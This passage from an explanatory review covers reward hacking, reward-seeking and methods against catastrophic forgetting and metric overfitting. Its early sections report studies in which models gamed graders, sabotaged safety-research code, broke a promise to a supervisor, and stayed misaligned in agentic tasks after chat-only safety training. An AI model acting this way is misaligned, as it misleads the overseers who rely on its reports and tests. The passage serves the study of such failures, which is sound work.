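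Carry-over is weaker when the training and the later use look very different. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments where such cheating earned the reward. This cheating, called reward hacking, satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. As the model learned to cheat, it also got worse on tests unrelated to cheating on code. For example, when the researchers asked it to help with code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

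The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using human preferences on chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled chats, but much of the bad behaviour remained in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps and uses tools. A developer who checked only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had worked. More varied safety training worked better, which suggests that the chat examples were too narrow, not that the behaviour was impossible to train away.

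### Learning to please the grader

A model can do well on every safety test without having learned what its trainers intended. If a grader rewards honest answers, a model that has learned to be honest and one that has learned to give graders what they want will both answer honestly, so no test on which the grader wants honesty can distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish them by changing what the model believes. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. The measurement goes as follows:

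1. Write thousands of artificial documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. For instance, the grader likes single quotation marks in code and the company's leadership likes double ones.
2. Write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
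4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they use single quotation marks.

If the copies differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is favouring the grader. The researchers use fine-tuning rather than prompting because a model that reads such a preference in its prompt may recognise that it is being tested. They need the second authority because a model trained only on the grader's supposed preference might infer that users share it. They first tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It mostly identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests.

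They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's preference influenced the model more as training went on, whether it conflicted with the preferences of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Little changed when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other.

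An experiment on honesty had more serious implications. This time the documents described a conflict between finishing a task at any cost and being honest. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its work only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
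|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers prefer to compare log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent can't move much closer to that limit. On that scale, the gap is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise at nearly the same rate before it had read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. This seems encouraging for safety training, but such a model might not stay honest when it thinks that nobody is grading.

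Training models to cheat through reward hacking made them shift further towards the grader's preferred coding style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

These results may not hold for every model trained with reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project on a training course, and Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce the effect.

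Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues published it on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind such changes so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. A separate toy mathematical model, in *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

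As a hypothetical example, suppose training has 1,000 episodes, and each success makes a strategy 1 per cent more common relative to the alternatives. A habit that works in only one environment succeeds only when that environment comes up, while reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants, succeeds in every episode. If reward-seeking starts 10,000 times rarer than each habit and there are two environments, each habit succeeds 500 times, and reward-seeking ends up about 70 times rarer than each habit. With 100 environments, each habit succeeds ten times, and reward-seeking ends up nearly twice as common as each habit.

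More varied examples are the standard fix for a model that has learned a shortcut, and they worked on the narrow chat training in Anthropic's study. If the hypothesis is right, though, adding more graded environments would not expose a model that has learned to please the grader, because that shortcut works in all of them. The o3 results do not test this directly, because they compare earlier and later stages of one run rather than more and less varied training.

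## How can a model learn the target without losing the main task?

A model can keep most of its main-task performance if training also uses information from before the change, such as the original examples, the old model's predictions or its old weights. This works less well when a small model has no spare capacity. Studies also often measure main-task performance only on the original test set or a few standard benchmarks.

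### Why narrow training erases earlier learning

Gradient descent changes a model's weights to lower the current loss. If that loss is computed only on new examples, it doesn't measure performance on the original task, so training can change weights that both tasks use and make the model lose earlier abilities. This is called catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show it. On original inputs the model outputs a, and the right answer is 1. On new inputs it outputs a + b, and the right answer is 0. The losses are

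**L_task = (a − 1)² and L_spec = (a + b)²**

Original training leaves a = 1 and b = 0, so L_task is 0 and L_spec is 1. Fine-tuning on L_spec alone gives both weights the same gradient, 2(a + b), so both fall by the same amount until a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. L_spec is then 0, but L_task has risen to 0.25. This increase was avoidable, because both losses would be 0 at a = 1 and b = −1. Training on L_task + λ · L_spec finds that solution for any positive λ.

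*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in its theoretical analysis: after enough training on a new body of text with no protection against forgetting, the model's knowledge depends only on that text, regardless of what it learned before.

Training only a few parameters does not prevent forgetting. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, in this case less than half a per cent of the model's size. These parameters still change the output of the layers they are attached to. The 14-billion-parameter model lost an average of 20.9 points across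 six general benchmarks and scored slightly below the 1.5-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning.

Standard training pipelines do much less damage. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 publicly released models with the versions they were built from and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Models trained on a broad mix of reasoning problems forgot less than models trained narrowly on code. Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in answer format. For example, some code models put their answers to multiple-choice questions inside Python programs, where the scoring software could miss them.

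### Replaying original data

Replay mixes examples of the original task into the new training data, which adds that task's loss, L_task, back into the training objective. This restored the reading ability BERT lost when it was trained on a test suite, and mixing pretraining data into InstructGPT's training worked the same way. Replaying one original example for each new one doubles the training compute.

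Many developers cannot get the original training data because companies rarely publish it, but a language model can generate a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a tiny model on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as the model learned the next. When the model first generated its own examples of the earlier tasks and then trained on them alongside the new ones, its accuracy on the earlier tasks did not drop.

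They also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To get replay data, they gave the model only the marker that opens a text and let it continue, which produced passages resembling its pretraining data. Keeping the model's predictions on these passages close to what they were before the Verilog training almost eliminated the drop in performance on three tests of science and general knowledge. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method in a larger system, combining some of the base model's published training data with text that the unmodified model generated.

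Researchers disagree about which substitutes work. Riemer and colleagues found that the text their models generated was too repetitive to help, but ordinary next-word training on public web text cut forgetting to about a third. In Marek and colleagues' Llama experiment, next-word training on another model's public data made forgetting worse. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn a second new distribution on top of Verilog. The two studies used different models, data and fine-tuning methods, so a developer would have to test a substitute before relying on it.

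Replay cannot help if the model lacks the capacity for both tasks. In the two-weight example, if b is stuck at 0, the best value of a is 1/(1 + λ), and any improvement on one task makes the other worse. Marek and colleagues found the same limit in a model with 6 million parameters. After a short pretraining, it could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but after pretraining on 17,000 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, it could not.

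Larger models should forget less, and in one set of experiments they did. Riemer and colleagues found the opposite: forgetting grew from 9.3 points in the smallest model to 20.9 in the largest. They used one learning rate for every size, chosen from trials on the 3-billion-parameter model, and it may have suited the largest model badly. A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but Marek and colleagues found that it needs proportionally more training steps, whereas replay allows fast training with little forgetting.

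### Replaying the examples most in danger

A developer who wants to fix one fault may have only a handful of examples and no wish to retrain on everything. Malon, Li and Kruus (2022), in *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites*, choose a few original examples that the fix would break:

1. Fine-tune the old model on ten examples of the fault until it gets all ten right.
2. Go through the original training data in random order and collect 20 examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.
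3. Return to the old model and fine-tune it on all 30 examples until it gets them all right.

The second step concentrates on original examples that conflict with the fix. After step 1, the model would still get most randomly chosen examples right, so they would add little.

They compared this method with two ways of limiting change. A weight limit stops the new weights from moving more than a set distance from the old ones. A KL penalty limits changes in the predictions instead. For each original example it adds

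**Σₖ p_old(k) · ln[ p_old(k) / p_new(k) ]**

where p(k) is the probability a model gives to label k. The sum, called the KL divergence, is zero when the predictions match. If the old model was split 90 to 10 between two labels and the new one is split 60 to 40, it is 0.23. Papers on forgetting usually put the penalty weight on this protective term, so a larger weight means less change.

The table shows BERT's results averaged over five sentence types from HANS, the challenge set on word overlap. The times are for one of the five types.

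| Method | HANS sentence type | MultiNLI (original task) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 0.3% | 83.8% | none |
| Ten examples alone | 98.6% | 81.2% | 11 seconds |
| Limit on total weight change | 98.6% | 81.6% | 15 seconds |
| Limit on each weight's change | 98.7% | 81.2% | 16 seconds |
| KL penalty | 100% | 82.3% | 15 seconds |
| In-danger examples | 97.2% | 83.7% | 25 seconds |
| Full retraining, ten examples mixed in | 40.3% | 83.5% | 3.5 hours |
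| Full retraining, half of each batch from the ten | 95.6% | 83.6% | 7 hours |

In-danger sampling had the highest accuracy on the original task of the fast methods for 11 of 13 sentence types, which came from three tasks. The KL penalty most often had the highest accuracy on the targeted fault. In one bad case, a sentiment test about whose opinion matters, in-danger sampling fixed more errors than any other method but lowered accuracy on the original task from 92.5 to 88.5 per cent.

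The comparison puts the alternatives at a disadvantage. The two weight limits gave identical results on all eight sentence types outside HANS, so they were probably too loose to have any effect there, and Malon and colleagues tried only one KL weight. The fast methods all did well on the HANS tests, but the test sentences came from the same templates as the ten examples, and the study measured no other behaviour. In-danger sampling still needs a small part of the original training data.

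Later work tried to predict which examples a language model would forget. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) found that replaying the predicted examples reduced forgetting when they corrected a model's individual errors. In a larger study, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024), they measured how much OLMo models forgot of up to 140,000 documents after learning each of 85 tasks. Similarity between a task and a document hardly predicted forgetting, with correlations below 0.1. Patterns of forgetting from earlier tasks predicted it much better, and Jin and Ren could use them to estimate a new task's effect on all the documents after measuring it on 30. Replaying the documents most at risk reduced forgetting significantly more than random replay. The estimate takes little compute for each new task, but someone must first fine-tune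 the model on many tasks to collect the earlier results.

Random replay is still a strong baseline. *SuRe* (2025) favoured surprising examples for replay and raised the average score from 76.9 to 77.2 on one group of task sequences and from 69.1 to 72.1 on another.

### Staying close to the old model

Limiting how far the weights can move requires only the old weights, but it can favour a solution that forgets the main task. In the two-weight example, the solution that forgets (0.5 and −0.5) is 0.71 away from the starting weights, while the one that satisfies both tasks (1 and −1) is 1.0 away.

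*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested which measures of change in a model best track how much it forgets. Across many fine-tuning runs of a small image network, a curve fitted to KL divergence from the old model, measured on the new task, explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change explained 34 to 58 per cent. In language models, KL divergence explained 71 per cent. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link across its models, methods and datasets, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27 per cent of the variation.

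Shenfeld and colleagues use KL to explain why reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than training on written answers in their experiments. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives and makes the successful ones more likely, so the model's predictions change less. When they trained the image network on labels chosen to solve the new task with the smallest possible KL, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can still reduce performance on other tasks, however, and InstructGPT's reward stage lowered several benchmark scores.

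A developer can compute a KL penalty on original inputs, as in Malon and colleagues' study, or only on the new ones. Using only new inputs requires no original data and raises compute by about half, or by less with LoRA. But the penalty then discourages the change that training is meant to produce. In the two-weight example, the old output on new inputs was 1 and the new task requires 0, so the penalty grows as the model learns the task.

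Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether methods such as a KL penalty protect behaviour far from the training data. Fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. A KL penalty on the new data largely prevented this, but it also hindered harmless learning, especially on an arithmetic task that required answers very different from the old model's. They cite other work in which a little further training without the penalty brought the harmful behaviour back.

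Mixing in random examples of good chat behaviour let the model learn its task, but protected it less and made more of its answers incoherent. Kaczér and colleagues got the best overall results by selecting the examples with the highest value of

**(L_bad − L_good) / (L_good + ε)**

L_good is the original model's loss on an example, L_bad is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating. As with in-danger sampling, the selected examples are those on which the misaligned models do worse than the original. The misaligned models were trained on other datasets, so a company could choose the examples before seeing a customer's data. The researchers also removed refusals, which had filled the top of the ranking and led to more incoherent answers.

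### Softening the signal from biased examples

Some methods try to prevent a shortcut during the original training, using no challenge examples at all. One way is to give less weight to examples that the shortcut already solves. A method called product of experts does this, but the model then learns little from those examples and loses accuracy on ordinary data. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, keep every example and lower the confidence that the model should have in its answer:

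1. Train a simple model that sees only the suspected shortcut, such as how many words two sentences share. Let β be the probability it gives to the correct label of an example.
2. Train an ordinary model, the teacher, on the full data and record its probability p̂(j) for each label j.
3. Replace these probabilities with softer ones and train a new model to match them.

The softened probability is

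**S(j) = p̂(j)^(1 − β) / Σₖ p̂(k)^(1 − β)**

Suppose the teacher assigns three labels probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent. If the shortcut model assigns the correct label 80 per cent, the new targets are about 47, 26 and 26 per cent. If it assigns that label only 10 per cent, the targets hardly change, at 87, 6 and 6 per cent.

This confidence regularisation raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1 to 69.1 per cent and left its accuracy on the MultiNLI development set unchanged at 84.3 per cent. Product of experts reached 69.2 per cent on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MultiNLI test set. Copying the teacher without softening its probabilities raised HANS accuracy to 64.4 per cent, so some of the gain came from the copying.

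The method did worse on Quora question pairs. Accuracy on duplicate pairs fell from 88.4 to 85.0 per cent, and accuracy on a challenge set of non-duplicates that share most of their words rose only from 9.8 to 19.8 per cent. The shortcut model gave the correct label a probability above 80 per cent for 53 per cent of Quora's training pairs, compared with 12 per cent for MultiNLI. Softening therefore left many Quora targets split almost evenly between the two labels, which gave the model little to learn from.

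Confidence regularisation needs no new data, but it roughly doubles the amount of training and requires developers to know the shortcut in advance. Utama and colleagues tested each model only on the shortcut it was meant to avoid, so their results do not show whether the model had learned other shortcuts.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight interpolation leaves fine-tuning unchanged and repairs the model afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, average each weight before and after fine-tuning:

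**θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁**

θ₀ is the old model, θ₁ is the fine-tuned one, and α sets the balance. The method, WiSE-FT, needs the old weights but no extra data or training. They applied it to CLIP, which can classify images without fine-tuning, and used test sets that included sketches, paintings and objects in unusual settings.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
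| Before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| After fine-tuning on ImageNet | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The average beat both models on both measures. It also scored 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model on six other shifts, including satellite images of new regions, and at most 0.3 points lower on the data used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used none of the shifted images, so this is good evidence of protection beyond the i.i.d. test set.

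Averaging two networks trained from different random starting points usually gives a useless model, so there is no general reason to expect such a result. Averaging seems to work here because fine-tuning begins at θ₀ and stays in a region where the weights between the two models also perform well. In the two-weight example, averaging only produces a compromise between the two models, with losses of 0.06 on the original task and 0.25 on the new one.

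Results for language models are mixed. *MergeBench* (2025) found that merged models kept more of the base model's knowledge, especially when the merge stayed close to the old weights. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), averaging an early and a late version of Gemma-2-2B kept the early version's variety of answers and the late version's single-try accuracy. But when Harmon and colleagues mixed even a little of the base model into Qwen2.5-Coder-7B or OpenThinker3-7B, performance fell, severely for OpenThinker3-7B. They suspect that long training had moved these models too far from their starting weights. A developer can check this with little compute, since trying another α takes only a new evaluation.

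### Tracing a trade-off curve

All these methods have a setting that exchanges protection for learning, so one result per method says little about which is better. A trade-off curve shows the whole range:

1. Choose values of λ that differ by a constant factor, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.
2. Train a model at each value, with several random seeds.
3. Measure the task metric and the specification metric on validation data, and plot one against the other.
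4. Discard any model that another beats on both measures. The rest form the frontier.
5. Repeat for the other method, and compare the two where they reach the same score on one measure.

Each combination of value and seed requires its own training run. Weight interpolation avoids this requirement, as does threshold adjustment when the target is a gap between groups' rates.

Riemer and colleagues' results show how single points can mislead. The table gives the average drop on general benchmarks and the gain on the new task, across four model sizes and five tasks. With replay, the model also trains on one passage of web text for each new example.

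| KL weight | General drop, no replay | New-task gain, no replay | General drop, with replay | New-task gain, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Suppose one team compares replay alone with a KL penalty of 0.01 alone. They would measure a drop of 5.4 points with replay and 1.2 with the penalty, and conclude that the penalty is safer. A second team using a penalty of 0.001 would measure a drop of 8.4 points and conclude that replay is safer. Both teams' measurements would be correct, but neither team would find that replay combined with a penalty of 0.001 beats replay alone on both measures, as the full table shows.

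A curve can still mislead if it leaves out the behaviour that changed. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at two learning rates. The resulting models differed by only 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by up to 8 points in accuracy under distribution shift, so a plot of ImageNet accuracy alone would have made them look nearly identical.

Averages can also hide losses within a single test. If a model forgets a tenth of the answers it knew and learns as many new ones, its score stays the same. Harmon and colleagues therefore count the questions that go from right to wrong, then subtract the number expected from lucky guesses. On a test with k choices, the expected share is

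**(1 − A₀) / (k − 1) · (1 − A₁)**

where A₀ and A₁ are the accuracies before and after training. With four choices and 80 per cent accuracy both times, luck accounts for about 1.3 per cent of questions. If 10 per cent went from right to wrong, the model has lost the answers to nearly 9 per cent of the test, although its score has not changed.

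## Should a metric be trained on or kept for testing?

A metric can guide training or provide independent evidence about the finished model, but it rarely does both well. Developers have to act on a failed test to fix the model, but if they train on the test itself, passing it is much weaker evidence that the model has improved. Using separate data for training and testing can solve this, provided the two sets differ enough that a shortcut learned from one does not work on the other.

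### What test builders recommend

Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) present their *CrowS-Pairs* benchmark as a measurement tool. It contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, the first sentence describes people in trailer parks as alcoholics, and the second describes people in mansions the same way. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns the more stereotypical sentence a higher likelihood, so the ideal is 50. BERT scored 60.5, and two stronger models of the time, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1 and 67.0.

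Nangia and colleagues argue against training a language model to predict these sentences, because that would defeat the purpose of measuring its bias. Roth and colleagues summarise this as advice to use the data for measuring bias and not for removing it, but Nangia and colleagues are less strict. They suggest in their conclusion that researchers might reduce bias by minimising a score like this one, though they warn that doing so without harming performance on other text would need better methods and perhaps more data. *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the benchmark to detect bias, and cautions that a model can be biased even if this test and a similar one detect no bias.

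Röttger and colleagues are more open to training. They suggest collecting or writing extra training examples that resemble the HateCheck tests a model failed. They think their BERT models would benefit from more examples of negated hate, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves. They also warn that the new examples might introduce unforeseen biases. This later happened when BERT learned from HateCheck to treat spaced-out letters as a sign of hate.

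In 2023, Luz de Araujo and Roth advised against training on behavioural tests for the time being, after BERT lost its reading ability when trained on them, though they expected that better training methods might change this. Replaying original data has since made the drop in main-task performance easier to avoid. The stronger reason for caution today is that gains often fail to carry over to new kinds of test.

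### Separate sets for training and testing

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Hatemoji*, built one dataset for training and another for testing. Hate speech filters of the time often missed hate written with emoji, such as when an emoji replaced the name of a group. The researchers wrote a test suite of 3,930 short statements, mostly from templates. For the training data, ten annotators wrote sentences meant to fool the current model, and the researchers retrained it after each of three weekly rounds. None of these annotators had worked on the test suite.

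Two precautions made shortcuts and forgetting less likely. The annotators paired each sentence with a nearly identical one that had the opposite label, so a model could not just learn that a particular emoji means hate. When choosing between versions of the model, the researchers gave half the weight to the newest test set and half to all the earlier ones, which contained hate without emoji.

The table shows results for the starting model and the versions trained after the first and third rounds. The first, fourth and fifth rows give accuracy, and the second and third give F1 for the hateful class.

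| Test | Before | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole emoji test suite | 77.9% | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| New emoji sentences written to fool a model | 49.0 | 76.9 | 75.5 |
| Text-only sentences written to fool a model | 84.7 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Suite statements with the emoji removed or put into words | 93.4% | 92.5% | 91.0% |
| Suite statements about unprotected targets, such as pizza | 91.7% | 91.7% | 87.6% |

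About 2,000 training examples produced nearly all of the improvement, and performance on text-only hate hardly changed. Kirk and colleagues conclude that there was no trade-off, but this is slightly too favourable, because the last two rows fell by 2.4 and 4.1 points over the three rounds. After one round, the model also flagged 55 per cent of neutral statements that a new manager belongs to some group. The text-only sentences are an imperfect check on the main task, because they came from annotators trying to fool a model rather than from ordinary posts. Even so, the results are good evidence that developers can act on a failed test and still have a useful test afterwards.

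### The case for each side

One argument for training on the metric is that leaving a known failure unfixed can harm the people a filter should protect. Röttger and colleagues note that a filter that misreads reclaimed slurs penalises the people whom hate speech targets. If a developer leaves this failure alone to keep the test clean, those people keep losing their posts. Keeping a test out of training also does not keep it fully clean if developers still use its scores to choose between models.

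The argument for keeping the metric out of training is about what a pass means. Let p be the share of models that really have a skill, a the chance that a model with the skill passes the test, and b the chance that a model without it passes. Among the models that pass, the share with the skill is

**p · a / [p · a + (1 − p) · b]**

Suppose that half of all models have the skill a test is meant to measure, that 95 per cent of these pass, and that 20 per cent of the others pass too. A pass then raises the probability that a model has the skill from 50 to 83 per cent. Now suppose developers train on examples like the test. Some models learn the skill, so the share with it rises to 60 per cent. But others learn shortcuts, so 90 per cent of the models without the skill now pass, while the pass rate for models with it stays at 95 per cent. A pass now raises the probability only from 60 to 61 per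 cent.

In this example the training was worth doing, but the test is now almost useless. Passing a fresh test, which models without the skill still pass only 20 per cent of the time, would raise the probability that the model has the skill from 60 to 88 per cent. On these numbers, it is better to train on one measure and judge the result by another, if a second measure exists or someone can afford to build one.

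There is evidence that minimising a bias measure can hide the problem. Nangia and colleagues cite a 2016 method that reduced gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. The method shrank the part of each list that lay along a "gender" direction. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that the bias remained in other forms.

Faults in a test also do more harm when a model is trained on it. In one CrowS-Pairs example, a horse rears as its rider looks at members of the Ku Klux Klan, and the rider is called either DeShawn or Hunter. A model that expects more alarm from DeShawn counts as biased on this pair, although a Black rider would have more reason for alarm. A few such pairs barely change an average over all 1,508, but training on them would push the model to ignore a real difference between the riders' situations.

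### An evaluation that could detect the damage

A developer who does train on a metric can look for side effects by comparing the new model with the old one on four kinds of measure:

- **The task metric, overall and by subgroup.** The developer should score each group separately as well as taking the average.
- **A second measure of the same property.** Different people should build it, or it should use real text where the training examples used templates. If only the trained metric improves, the model has probably learned something specific to that test.
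- **Measures of other properties.** Better handling of negation might come with worse handling of spelling mistakes, or with a wider gap between groups.
- **Whole categories held out of training.** The developer should leave out an entire type of behaviour, not just some of its sentences, and test the model on it.

The old model should be as well tuned as the new one, and each group needs enough examples for a reliable score. At least one test should stay unused until the end, because each decision based on a test makes its later results less independent.

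In an invented example, a clinic uses a model to pick out messages that need a same-day reply. The model often marks "I have no chest pain" as urgent, so the developers fine-tune it on template sentences. Half of these report a symptom and are labeled "urgent", and the other half deny one and are labeled "not urgent". The table shows accuracy before and after this training.

| Measure | Before | After |
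|---|---|---|
| New sentences from the training templates | 62% | 97% |
| All 10,000 held-out messages from patients | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| – 9,000 from patients who have not had surgery | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| – 1,000 from patients recovering from surgery | 86.5% | 80.5% |
| 400 real messages containing a negation | 80% | 73% |
| Messages with spelling mistakes | 85% | 84% |
| Held-out category: problems that have not stopped | 71% | 38% |

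The first two rows show that the new model gained 35 points on negation and lost only 0.6 on the main task. The other rows show that it learned to treat "no" and "not" as signs that a message can wait. This works when patients deny symptoms but fails for messages like "The bleeding hasn't stopped". As a result, the model makes 60 more errors per 1,000 messages from patients recovering from surgery, mostly by leaving urgent messages for later. It also became worse at handling negation in real messages, the problem the developers set out to fix.

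The clinic should keep the old model for now. The developers could then add correctly labeled sentences about continuing problems to the training data, mixed with original messages. Because the next version would be trained on that category, they would have to hold out a different one, such as double negatives, to test it.

### What published papers advise

Researchers who propose metrics seldom say how developers should use them. Roth and colleagues found that 59 of the 74 papers they reviewed gave no advice on using the metric during development, and only 30 stated the scope or limits of their method.

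Some of the advice in the other 15 papers is hard to act on. Some papers say that a test should supplement ordinary evaluation, but not what to do when the two disagree. Others leave the decision to domain experts without saying what the experts should consider. Three papers recommend using the metric to find and fix errors, which is more practical but raises the question of how to fix an error without training on the test. The only concrete recommendation was Pfohl and colleagues' advice on calibration and thresholds.

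A developer who took a metric from this literature would usually have had to work out alone whether to train on it or keep it for testing. Researchers who gave no guidance on this in their papers may still have had a view.

### When the law rewards passing

A developer can ignore a research benchmark, but not a test on which legal compliance depends. Roth and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act creates tests of this second kind. The Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and states them in broad terms such as accuracy and robustness. Technical standards then supply the detail:

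1. The European Commission asks European standards organisations to write a standard for a requirement.
2. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard.
3. The law presumes that a system meeting the standard also meets the corresponding requirement, unless someone shows otherwise.

According to Roth and colleagues, this arrangement rests on two unstated assumptions: that every requirement has at least one accurate metric, and that adapting a system to pass will not harm its overall performance. The Act gives no guidance on how to improve a system that fails. Developers may choose their own methods, including training directly on the required metric, and the Act does not require them to check what else changed when they made the system pass.

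The first assumption is doubtful for fairness, since reasonable fairness criteria can contradict each other. The evidence on adversarial training and test suites contradicts the second as a general rule. The Act offers some protection because it requires high-risk systems to be accurate as well as robust, but an average accuracy threshold might not be enough. If a standard required 90 per cent, the clinic's new model would pass with 90.4, despite its much worse results for surgical patients. A model like this would be less likely to pass if the standard also required results by subgroup and tests that the developer had not seen.

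Roth and colleagues also question whether standards organisations should have so much influence over these choices, because the effects of choosing a metric are harder to predict for AI than for most other products. In November 2026, the Commission was asked to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

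Roth and colleagues' argument about liability needs updating, because it cites a proposed AI Liability Directive that the Commission said in its 2025 work programme it would withdraw. Under that proposal, a claimant could more easily show that a company had caused harm if the company had broken the rules. Their argument also concerns the Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024 and which requires courts to consider product safety rules when they decide whether a product is defective. Roth and colleagues therefore expect claims against systems that meet harmonised standards to become much harder to win. A company could then have a legal reason to meet the standard even if doing so made its system worse.

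The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as machinery. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates, partly because the standards organisations had missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the changes in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only bought time, though her complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

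Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies the first harmonised standard as EN 18286:2026, which appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The other standards were still in development that month, so no harmonised standard set a fairness or robustness test that developers could train on.
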